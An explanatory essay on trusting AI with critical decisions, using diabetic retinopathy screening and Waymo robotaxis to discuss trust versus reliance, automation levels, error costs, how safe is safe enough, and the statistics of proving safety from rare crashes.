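# Can AI systems be trusted with critical decisions? The cases of medical diagnosis and autonomous driving

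## What does it mean to trust an AI system with a critical decision?

An AI system makes a critical decision when a wrong output can kill or injure someone. Driverless cars and programs that screen medical images already make such decisions on public roads and in clinics. Philosophers, engineers and regulators mean different things by "trusting" these systems, and two decisions help distinguish the meanings.

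Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if untreated. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company IDx to market IDx-DR, a program that looks for the disease in photographs. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, a doctor uploads pictures of the patient's retinas to a server, and the program returns one of two results if the pictures are good enough to read. The patient gets a referral if the result is more than mild retinopathy and goes home if it is negative. Malvina Eydelman, an FDA official, noted that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor in a given year. A negative result from the program may therefore be the only opinion a patient gets on their retinas for some time.

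The driving case comes from Austin, Texas, where Alphabet's company Waymo runs driverless taxis. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, describes how an empty Waymo car encountered a school bus shortly before eight on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus was loading children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to wait. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to remote assistance, staff who respond to queries from driverless cars but do not steer them, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

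### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

To rely on a system is to act on its output, or to let it act, without checking the decision oneself. The patient who goes home relies on IDx-DR in this sense. Much of the philosophical literature starts from the view that trust requires more than reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argues that to trust a person is to depend on her good will towards oneself, whereas mere reliance can rest on her habits, her fears or her interest in profit. In Baier's example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. Reliance can also continue after trust is gone. For example, after someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there and count on the security guards.

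Two further parts of Baier's analysis also apply to machines. First, trust has the form "A trusts B with C", where C is some particular thing that A cares about, so the question of whether someone trusts a system is incomplete until it specifies what they are trusting it with. Second, B usually has some discretion in looking after C, within limits. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind his intentions, because the parents never entrusted him with the decoration.

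Trustworthiness, unlike trust, consists of the qualities of a system, and of those behind it, that would justify relying on it, whether or not anyone does. The philosopher Onora O'Neill objects to the common complaint that society needs more trust. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she argues that people have to judge trustworthiness, and that trust is the response. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work for Britain's national research assessment, lists competence, honesty and reliability in the specific matter at hand as the qualities to judge. Judging them includes refusing trust intelligently as well as placing it. By O'Neill's standard, a campaign that made the public more confident in driverless cars would do no good unless the cars deserved that confidence.

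Engineers reached a similar position from studies of autopilots and factory controllers. John Lee and Katrina See reviewed that research in *Trust in automation* (2004) and defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, the behaviour that may follow from it. An operator who trusts a machine may still lack the time to switch it on. In their account, trust should match the machine's real capability. Overtrust is confidence that exceeds capability, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in while a faulty navigation system took them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Distrust is confidence that falls short of capability, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See use "resolution"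 to describe how closely trust follows changes in capability. Someone who is equally confident in a car's automated steering in sunshine and in heavy rain has trust with poor resolution, even if their level of trust is right on average.

The goal is appropriate reliance, which means relying on a system where it is right and not where it is wrong. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) applies this idea to automated driving. A driver who trusts the car too little keeps driving when the car would have driven more safely, and a driver who trusts it too much endangers himself and other road users.

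### Can anyone trust a machine, or only rely on it?

Lee and See allow the "agent" in their definition to be a piece of automation, but many philosophers disagree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports that many who work on the subject deny that a person trusts a chair by sitting on it, or the weather by dressing for a mild day, even though the person is vulnerable if the chair collapses or the temperature drops. On that view, an image classifier is like the chair. It can fail a patient but not betray her, because it has no good will for her to depend on.

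Lee and See can reply that people respond to computers socially, and that studies in laboratories and workplaces have found an attitude towards automation that researchers can measure consistently and that affects whether people use it. A philosopher in Baier's tradition can accept this evidence, which shows that people have something like trust in machines but not whether that attitude is appropriate. The philosophers seem to have the stronger argument about software that grades retinal images or steers a car, because neither system has anything corresponding to good will. If so, "trust in AI" is shorthand for reliance on the machine, or for trust in the people who made or approved it.

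What counts as evidence depends on whether one is trusting the system or the company behind it. For the system, the evidence is performance. O'Neill's requirement of honesty does not apply to a program that outputs a wrong result, but it applies in full to the company that reports the program's faults. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that a system can perform badly while the company reports the fault. Waymo explained the fault to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in a report published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release of August 2025 had changed how its cars predict the behaviour of other road users. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and moved off again. The company updated every affected car by 17 November and decided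 on a formal recall in December.

That candour counts in Waymo's favour, but it is unclear whether the remedy worked. Regulators opened a further inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents had come after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) put the number of vehicles covered at 2,895. The Austin incident of 12 January was one that came after the update, but it had a different cause. The car did wait, and a person gave it the wrong answer.

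Some philosophers doubt that a company can be trustworthy in any sense beyond the one in which a chair is. Clark (2024), in a doctoral thesis, argues that one form of trustworthiness rests on an obligation people take on when they offer their own reliability as a reason for others to act. Waymo made such an offer when its chief safety officer said the company was "confident that our safety performance around school buses is superior to human drivers" (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). A company that makes this claim has an obligation to the public that the claim be true, and its software cannot have such an obligation. People who doubt the company's good will can still rely on its fear of recalls, much as Baier's customers rely on the guards. Few patients could assess either IDx or its program, so in practice most rely on the FDA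 to have assessed them.

### Who takes the risk

A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the ride and can choose another. A patient encounters IDx-DR through her doctor, so she trusts the doctor, who relies on the program, and she may never learn the program's name. A child crossing the road to a school bus has not chosen to rely on the approaching car. Baier defines trust as accepted vulnerability, and by that definition the child is exposed to the car but does not trust it.

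The school district in Austin tried to withhold acceptance on the children's behalf by asking Waymo to halt operations while school buses were running. A district spokesperson said the company refused, according to CBS News. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's district also asked Waymo not to offer rides at the start and end of the school day. Medicine puts fewer bystanders at risk, because a wrong screening result mostly harms the person who had the test.

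Regulators accept risk on everyone else's behalf, and they can demand evidence that passengers and patients never see, including recall reports. A passenger may reasonably risk her own safety on a good impression from a few rides, but a regulator needs stronger evidence because the decision also affects people who have no say in it, such as children at a bus stop.

### Assistive and autonomous systems

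An assistive system advises or supports a person who remains in charge of the decision. An autonomous system's decision takes effect without a person approving it first. In driving, the common vocabulary comes from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by the engineering standards body SAE International, which defines six levels of automation. The table combines its names for the levels with the plain descriptions in PAVE's public education handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

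| Level | What the feature does | What the person must do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No Driving Automation | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drive | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1: Driver Assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Drive, and supervise constantly | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control |
| 2: Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Drive, and supervise constantly | Lane centring with adaptive cruise control |
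| 3: Conditional Driving Automation | Drives in limited conditions | Take over when the feature requests it | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4: High Driving Automation | Drives in limited conditions | Nothing while it is engaged | Local driverless taxi |
| 5: Full Driving Automation | Drives in all conditions | Nothing while it is engaged | Driverless car for any road |

The important line is between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 and below, the person is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. According to SAE International, a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. The level applies to the feature in use at the time, so one car can operate at several levels on a single trip. A safety record built at level 2 therefore reflects the combined performance of the machine and a human, who may or may not be attentive. It cannot show how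 safe a level 4 taxi is. That record has to come from rider-only miles, which a car covers with no human driver in the vehicle.

Medicine has a looser scale. The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes that American doctors use for billing, sorts AI services into three groups. The AMA's *3 key terms that will forge the future of health care AI* explains that assistive software detects something relevant, such as a suspicious spot on a scan, and leaves the interpretation to a physician. Augmentative software analyses or quantifies, for example by producing a risk score. Autonomous software draws the conclusion, and the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* divides it into three levels by what the physician then has to do. At Level I, she must act before anything happens. At Level II, the software starts diagnosis or treatment but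 gives her a chance to override it. At Level III, it starts treatment unless she contests it on her own initiative. The AMA revised its definitions in May 2026 and kept the three groups. Although Level I is labelled autonomous, it is assistive if the test is whether a decision takes effect without approval.

Even that test misses a difference between IDx-DR's positive and negative results. The program is in effect assistive when it flags a patient, because a specialist then examines her and can correct an error. It is in effect autonomous when it clears her, because nothing further happens and nobody is in a position to notice a mistake.

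Makers design both kinds of system, and regulators approve them, for particular roads, weather, patients or equipment. Engineers of driverless cars call these operating conditions the operational design domain. For IDx-DR, the FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* (2018) specifies adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, photographed with one model of camera, and warns patients not to rely on the program to find any other disease. A doctor who took a negative result as evidence against glaucoma would be trusting the program with a job it was not designed or approved to do.

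A clinic can confirm the patient's age and the camera model before taking a picture, but a car may reach the limits of the conditions it was designed for while moving at speed. In May 2026, Waymo disclosed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane they might be unable to cross.

### How to count errors

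Take 1,000 people with diabetes, of whom 100 have the disease that a test looks for. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. At a sensitivity of 87%, the test flags 87 of the 100, and the other 13 are misses. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. At 90%, it clears 810 of the remaining 900 and raises 90 false alarms. (The trade magazine CLP gave IDx-DR's trial figures as 87.4% and 89.5%.)

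A patient cannot learn from sensitivity and specificity alone how likely her result is to be right. Of the 177 people the test flags, 87 have the disease, or about half. Of the 823 it clears, 13 have it, or about 1 in 63. Both shares depend on how common the disease is. If only 20 of the 1,000 had it, the same test would flag about 17 of them along with 98 healthy people. Makers can usually raise sensitivity by lowering the score at which the program calls an image positive, but this reduces specificity, so neither figure means much without the other.

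Driving has misses and false alarms too. The answer "No" in Austin was a miss, and braking hard for a drifting plastic bag is a false alarm. But the usual summary is the crash rate per million miles. A fleet with 10 crashes in 5 million miles has a rate of 2. The human benchmark is the rate of people doing the same task under conditions as similar as the data allow. If people driving the same streets have 4 crashes per million miles, the fleet's rate is half the human benchmark.

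Errors per mile is a poor measure for some errors. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its school bus inquiry (*Investigation* PE25013) in October 2025. The recall report to NHTSA lists 12 citations for the school bus fault over roughly seven weeks, or fewer than one per million miles. But there was no stopped school bus in sight on nearly all of those miles. A parent would want to know the number of errors per stopped bus, and citations include only the errors that somebody caught.

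### What trust could rest on

The patient and the child at the bus stop cannot inspect the decisions their safety depends on, so any justified trust has to rest on something else. The most direct ground is measured reliability, an error rate for the same task in the same conditions. It is also the hardest to get for the errors that matter most, because they are rare. Knowing a system's limits partly makes up for this, because even a system with a mediocre average is safe to use if people can tell beforehand which cases it gets wrong. A check can catch errors that nobody predicted, but only if the check works, and in Austin the check on Waymo's car produced the error itself.

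The last ground for trust is that someone answers for errors by explaining them, fixing their cause and compensating anyone who was hurt. Software cannot do any of this on its own behalf, and some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, in which a machine's decision causes harm but it seems unfair to blame any person. A named company or doctor who will be held responsible for mistakes has a reason to prevent them, which gives people some reason to rely on the machine even if they don't know whether the company means well.

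## How much better than a person must a system be before it decides alone?

A measured error rate justifies relying on a system only if the rate is low enough, and people disagree about what to compare it with. The choice of comparison matters most for an autonomous system, because nobody is there to catch its mistake before it affects a patient or pedestrian. Four standards are in common use.

### The candidate standards

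The lowest bar is to be safer than the average person. In driving, this is called "positive risk balance". *Risk Management Core* (2023) attributes it to Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which held that introducing the cars should bring risk below that of human driving. The argument for this bar is that even a small improvement would save many lives. About 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, according to an estimate cited in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026). If cars that were 10% safer did all the driving, about 3,700 fewer people would die each year. But the average includes drunk, exhausted and texting drivers, so a careful driver who hands over to a car that is only as safe as the average takes on more risk. A national average can also be the wrong figure to use. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*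 (2020) recommends comparing a car with people driving in the same conditions, since a car that never leaves quiet suburban streets should have few fatal crashes anyway.

A stricter standard is to compare the system with a careful, sober driver, or in medicine with a specialist. British law applies a version of this standard to self-driving cars. No licensing authority would pass a learner who drove only as well as the average of the country's drunk and sober drivers, and it is hard to see why a machine should be held to a lower standard. But the stricter standard would rule out some machines that would save lives, such as a car that drives slightly worse than a sober person but far better than a drunk one, if it took drunk people home. It is also harder to apply, because researchers have much better data on how many crashes involve drunk drivers than on how many miles sober people drive.

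Other proposals require the machine to beat people by a set multiple. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, report suggestions ranging from 2 to 100 times as safe. A margin protects against errors in measurement. A car that appears 10% safer than people may really be more dangerous, but this is much less likely for a car that appears five times as safe. But Liu and colleagues note that the proposed multiples lack a scientific foundation. A higher multiple also keeps the cars off the road for longer.

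The last standard is the care actually available. Suppose an eye doctor catches 96 of every 100 cases of retinopathy and IDx-DR catches 87. Of 100 people with the disease, only about 50 see an eye doctor in a given year, and the doctors find 48 cases. If all 100 visit a family clinic that has IDx-DR, the program finds 87. It is less accurate than the doctors but finds nearly twice as many cases because it reaches more people. However, among the 50 patients who would have seen a doctor, the program would find 43 or 44 cases instead of 48.

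The objection to this standard is that poor care is sometimes the only care available because someone decided not to pay for better. A health service could install a mediocre program in a district with no eye doctors, meet the standard, and then feel less pressure to send any.

In driving, the alternative to the system depends on who is at risk. Someone who takes a driverless taxi would usually have ridden with a sober professional instead, so the average motorist is too low a standard for her. A pedestrian would otherwise have faced the usual mix of drivers on that street, including drunk ones.

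### What a miss costs

A system can make fewer errors of one kind than a person but more of another, yet these standards all treat "better" as a single scale. Decision theory accounts for the different kinds of error by weighting each according to its severity.

Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease. Let C_FN be the cost of missing it (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive), and count a correct decision as costing nothing. If a program sends the patient home, the expected cost is p × C_FN. If it refers her to a specialist, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Referral is the better choice when

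p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a disease does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, a program should refer anyone whose probability of having the disease is above 1/51, or about 2%. It is therefore right to refer some people who are almost 98% likely to be healthy.

In the earlier example of 1,000 people with diabetes, the test cleared 823, including 13 who were ill. The average risk among those it cleared was 1.6%, just under the threshold, so sending them home was defensible. If a miss were 63 times as bad as a false alarm, it would be better to refer all 1,000 without testing them.

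The table compares four policies for the same 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. The cautious setting is an invented version of the test with 97% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Harm is measured in units of one false alarm.

| Policy | Accuracy | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts 50 | Cost if a miss counts 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear everyone | 90.0% | 100 | 0 | 5,000 | 500 |
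| Standard setting | 89.7% | 13 | 90 | 740 | 155 |
| Cautious setting | 81.7% | 3 | 180 | 330 | 195 |
| Refer everyone | 10.0% | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

Clearing everyone has the highest accuracy but finds no disease. The cautious setting is eight points less accurate than the standard one, yet its weighted error total is less than half as large if a miss counts 50. If a miss counts 5, its total is larger. Accuracy is therefore not enough to determine whether a system is good enough, and neither are sensitivity and specificity until someone has decided how bad each error is.

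How much worse a missed case is than a false alarm is a value judgement. A patient who dreads blindness may think a miss is hundreds of times worse than a wasted appointment, while a clinic with a long waiting list for specialists may consider the difference smaller. A doctor using an assistive program can weigh this for each patient, but the maker of an autonomous program has already weighed it for everybody by choosing the score at which an image counts as positive.

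Cars face the same trade-off. If hitting a pedestrian is 10,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, a car should brake even when the chance of a pedestrian is only about 1 in 10,000, which means it will brake for many shadows. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 27% of respondents to a survey by Cox Automotive, which sells services and software to the car trade, thought a robotaxi might be too cautious and hesitant.

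### Releasing cars early or waiting

The strongest case for a low bar in driving comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research organisation. Their *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) describes a model that estimates annual road deaths with and without driverless cars. Users must supply their own assumptions about how much people will drive, how quickly they will adopt the cars, how safe the cars will be at first, how fast they will improve, whether older ones can receive upgrades, and how much safer ordinary cars will become.

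In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves used the model to compare two policies. One allows self-driving cars on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the 500 possible futures they tried, waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long term, and in some it caused more than half a million additional deaths.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two possible futures. In the first, Americans can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than human drivers. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040. Buyers then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.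 Most of the difference seems to come from the spread of the cars rather than their quality, because the technology is nearly perfect only five years later in the second future, while the cars in the first start replacing human drivers 20 years earlier.

The result depends on the cars continuing to improve, mainly through use. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that cars could get much safer quickly without widespread deployment. Waymo has since followed a path between their two policies. It runs a few thousand of its own taxis in cities it chooses, so its software drives in real traffic, but a fault affects fewer people than it would in cars on general sale. If that is enough to produce very safe cars, holding cars for general sale to a strict standard would lead to fewer lost lives than the model suggests.

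Driverless cars may also reduce crashes by less than the 90% that advocates often promise. Advocates base that figure on the fact that human error plays a part in more than 90% of crashes. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) argue in *How safe is safe enough?* that some of those crashes would have happened even with a faultless driver, and that machines may cause new kinds of crashes.

A different objection is that early deaths could turn the public against the cars and delay adoption. Groves accepted that society may tolerate mistakes by machines less than mistakes by people, according to Courthouse News. Kalra told RAND's magazine that a backlash could halt the industry and so cause the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Some evidence supports her worry. Shariff and colleagues cite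 polls by the American Automobile Association (AAA) in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Observers partly blamed the rise on deaths involving Uber's and Tesla's systems.

In RAND's two futures, though, a backlash would have to keep the cars off the road for about 20 years to cancel the whole benefit of early release. A ban of two or three years would cancel far less of it, unless the ban also stopped companies from improving the cars or left people unwilling to use them afterwards. The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid preventable early deaths, but a weaker reason to wait for near perfection. Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of the driverless vehicle company Nuro when RAND published the work. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the work, and the full study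 went through peer review.

### How the risk is shared

Total deaths can fall while deaths in one group rise. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians and cyclists each year, and driverless cars would kill 30 in each group. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but deaths among pedestrians and cyclists would rise by half. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that a change like this may be unethical even though it saves lives overall.

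Engineers could cause such a shift unintentionally. A car that minimises its own risk might keep well clear of a lorry by passing close to a cyclist. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares this approach with one that balances the risks of everyone on the road. The balanced method reduced total risk the most, and it did so by putting the car itself at slightly higher risk, much as human drivers do.

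Even if driverless cars lower the risk for every group, some of the people they kill would have lived had humans been driving. This seems a weak objection on its own. Nobody can know in advance who those people will be, and each pedestrian is less likely to die than before, so each has a reason to welcome the change. But if the change makes people in cars safer by putting cyclists in more danger, cyclists don't have that reason.

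*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that the amount of risk road users bear should take account of how vulnerable they are and whether they chose and consented to that risk. Pedestrians are highly vulnerable, often have no other way to get where they are going, and have not consented to the risk.

Patients are in a stronger position, at least in theory. In a paper on patient rights in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*, Thomas Ploug and colleagues argue that regulating medical AI by its level of risk is not enough. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination* lists the rights they propose, which include requesting an explanation, giving or withdrawing consent, and seeking a second opinion. Patients could also refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without their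 consent.

For a patient whom IDx-DR clears, the right to a second opinion matters most, but it helps her little if she does not know that a program made the decision, or if the clinic bought the program because there was no specialist nearby.

Pedestrians cannot opt out of traffic, and the closest they can come to consenting to driverless cars is through rules made by a government that answers to them. Many Americans seem to agree. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars and 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The organisation commissioned the poll and campaigns for such requirements, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

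### What people demand

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked people in China whether they would accept various levels of risk, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. Some respondents judged human driving and the others judged self-driving cars. For equal shares of the two groups to accept the risk, the death rate for self-driving cars had to be a quarter to a fifth of the rate for human drivers. Liu and colleagues found much the same in South Korea.

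Four to five times as safe means 75% to 80% fewer deaths, so the public's standard is close to the stricter policy that RAND warned against. But that standard should not be taken too literally. In the same surveys, half of the Korean respondents would accept no more than about one death a year per 100,000 people from human drivers. The real rate was 8.5, so by their own stated standard they should have refused to travel on Korean roads at all.

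Shariff and colleagues surveyed 1,745 Americans, and only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of the accidents average drivers have. One reason was that most respondents had a high opinion of their own driving. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would be avoided if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated themselves more highly demanded a safer car.

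Another reason is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does as well as a person or better. In a 2015 study of forecasts of students' performance, Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. In 2019, Longoni and colleagues found that people resist AI in medical diagnosis. Shariff and colleagues looked for the same aversion in driving with 1,925 online participants, who on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. The researchers told half of the participants that most people overrate their own driving. Those participants then rated themselves lower and required less safety from human drivers, but the level they required from the self-driving car hardly changed.

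The gap between 68 and 79 is real but modest. People also hold a stranger at the wheel to a high standard, so much of their apparent distrust of machines is a general reluctance to let someone else drive. Some people are even more lenient with machines. In another of the surveys, 19 respondents would have ridden in a self-driving car that ranked among the very worst drivers in the country, while only one would have accepted a human driver that bad.

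In recent polls, most Americans are still wary of self-driving cars, but people who have ridden in one are less so. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults in which 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one. Among those who had ridden in one, 40% were extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* describes AAA's 2025 survey, in which 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% a year earlier, and six in ten were afraid to ride in one. Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy.

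The Cox Automotive survey is more favourable, finding that 55% of Americans are open to using robotaxis and 18% have used one, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. The 18% is more than three times Pew's figure. A few months of growth probably cannot explain the gap, so the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people. Marketplace adds that 83% of riders thought better of the cars after a trip, while 64% of those who had never taken one wanted them to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. People who choose to ride are likely to be keener from the start, so the polls cannot show how far a ride would change a frightened person's mind. A pleasant trip is also poor evidence of safety, since almost every trip with a mediocre driver ends without a crash.

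### When a stricter standard is reasonable

There are some good reasons to demand more of a machine than of a person. A software fault can affect many cars at once, as the school bus fault in Waymo's August 2025 release did, while a careless driver endangers only the people around one car. Uncertainty about the true crash rate also justifies a margin, as does any sign that the machine shifts risk onto people outside the car.

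Other reasons look like bias. A driver who overrates himself will turn down a car that would make him safer. News coverage also distorts judgement. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, and Shariff and colleagues point out that the death caused by a self-driving Uber drew far more attention than any of the others. They also describe an experiment on "betrayal aversion", a particular dislike of harm from something meant to protect. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself, even though the first carried nearly double the total risk.

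It is harder to classify people who reject a machine after hearing that it is exactly as safe as a human. Liu and colleagues described either a taxi driver or a self-driving car to 292 Chinese students, each with the average safety of all human drivers. The students found the risk of the self-driving car less acceptable because they trusted its driving less, not because they feared it more. Some may not have believed the safety figure. That doubt is reasonable, since rare events are hard to measure, and better evidence should reduce the safety margin they ask for. If someone believed the figure, knew that nobody else was worse off, and still demanded a machine several times safer, the demand would be a bias or a matter of taste.

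A passenger can act on that preference with little harm to others by calling a human driver. If a regulator did the same, people would die in crashes that the machines would have avoided. The margin a regulator requires should therefore depend on who bears the risk, and it should shrink as the evidence improves. By that reasoning, a clinic with no eye doctor nearby may be right to use a program that misses more cases than a specialist would, but a driverless taxi company should have to show that its cars are safer than sober professional drivers.

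## How can an error rate be known when serious errors are rare?

The direct way to show that a taxi company's driverless cars are safer than human drivers is to count crashes. But in the United States about one person dies for every 90 million miles driven, so even a dangerous fleet can drive millions of miles without killing anyone.

### What a record without deaths can prove

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − r. If each mile is independent of the others, the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. When r is very small, this is almost exactly

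e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718.

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a tester needs a distance so long that a fleet with rate r would have only a 5% chance of covering it without a death:

e^(−rn) = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives rn = 2.996, so

n ≈ 3/r.

If a program misses none of 100 patients with severe disease, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three, and it works for any rare event.

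According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), 1.10 people died per 100 million miles on US roads in 2025. A fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was lower. The distance depends on the benchmark. In the first quarter of 2026, the rate was 0.47 in Minnesota, which would require about 640 million miles, and 1.60 in Mississippi, which would require about 190 million. National estimates also differ. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's figure was 1.02, as reported in FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), while the non-profit National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gave 1.12.

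Cars that are safer than human drivers often fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of covering 273 million miles without a death, and a fleet with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. If a death occurs, the test can continue, but the required distance rises to about 430 million miles, and to about 570 million after a second death.

### How many miles a comparison takes

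*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) contains the best-known version of this calculation. It uses a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and also calculates how far cars would have to drive if they did have crashes. The table gives the results for three human benchmarks.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
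| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rate is no higher than the benchmark, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The cars are better than people, if they are truly 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row comes from the formula

n = b × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (a − b))²,

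where a is the human rate and b is the true rate of the cars. The number 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of recognising cars that really are safer. For deaths, a is 1.09 and b is 0.872 per 100 million miles. Because the formula squares the gap between the rates, small improvements are extremely hard to detect. Cars that were 5% better than people would need 215 billion miles.

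Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Waymo now has more than 4,000 cars and added 50 million miles in one quarter, according to the French technology site Clubic. At that pace, it would still need more than 50 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also asked what a company could prove before selling its cars, whereas Waymo drove most of its miles with the public already exposed to the risk.

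### Three serious crashes in 271 million miles

Researchers can calculate a crash rate only for operators that publish their mileage, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out. Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles up to June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.82%. These figures imply that human drivers would have had 58 such crashes and that Waymo had 3. The results for individual cities imply the same total, with two in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

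A fleet with the same underlying risk could easily have had one crash or six instead of three. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each count when events are rare and independent. If the true average for that distance were 8.8 crashes, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be only 2.5%, and if it were 0.6, the chance of seeing three or more would also be 2.5%. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. Dividing both ends by 58 puts Waymo's rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%.

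That is strong evidence of a large reduction, but it is too imprecise to show small changes. Waymo had earlier reported a 92% reduction. One more serious crash would have lowered the latest figure to 93%, so the rise from 92% to 95% is not evidence that the cars have improved.

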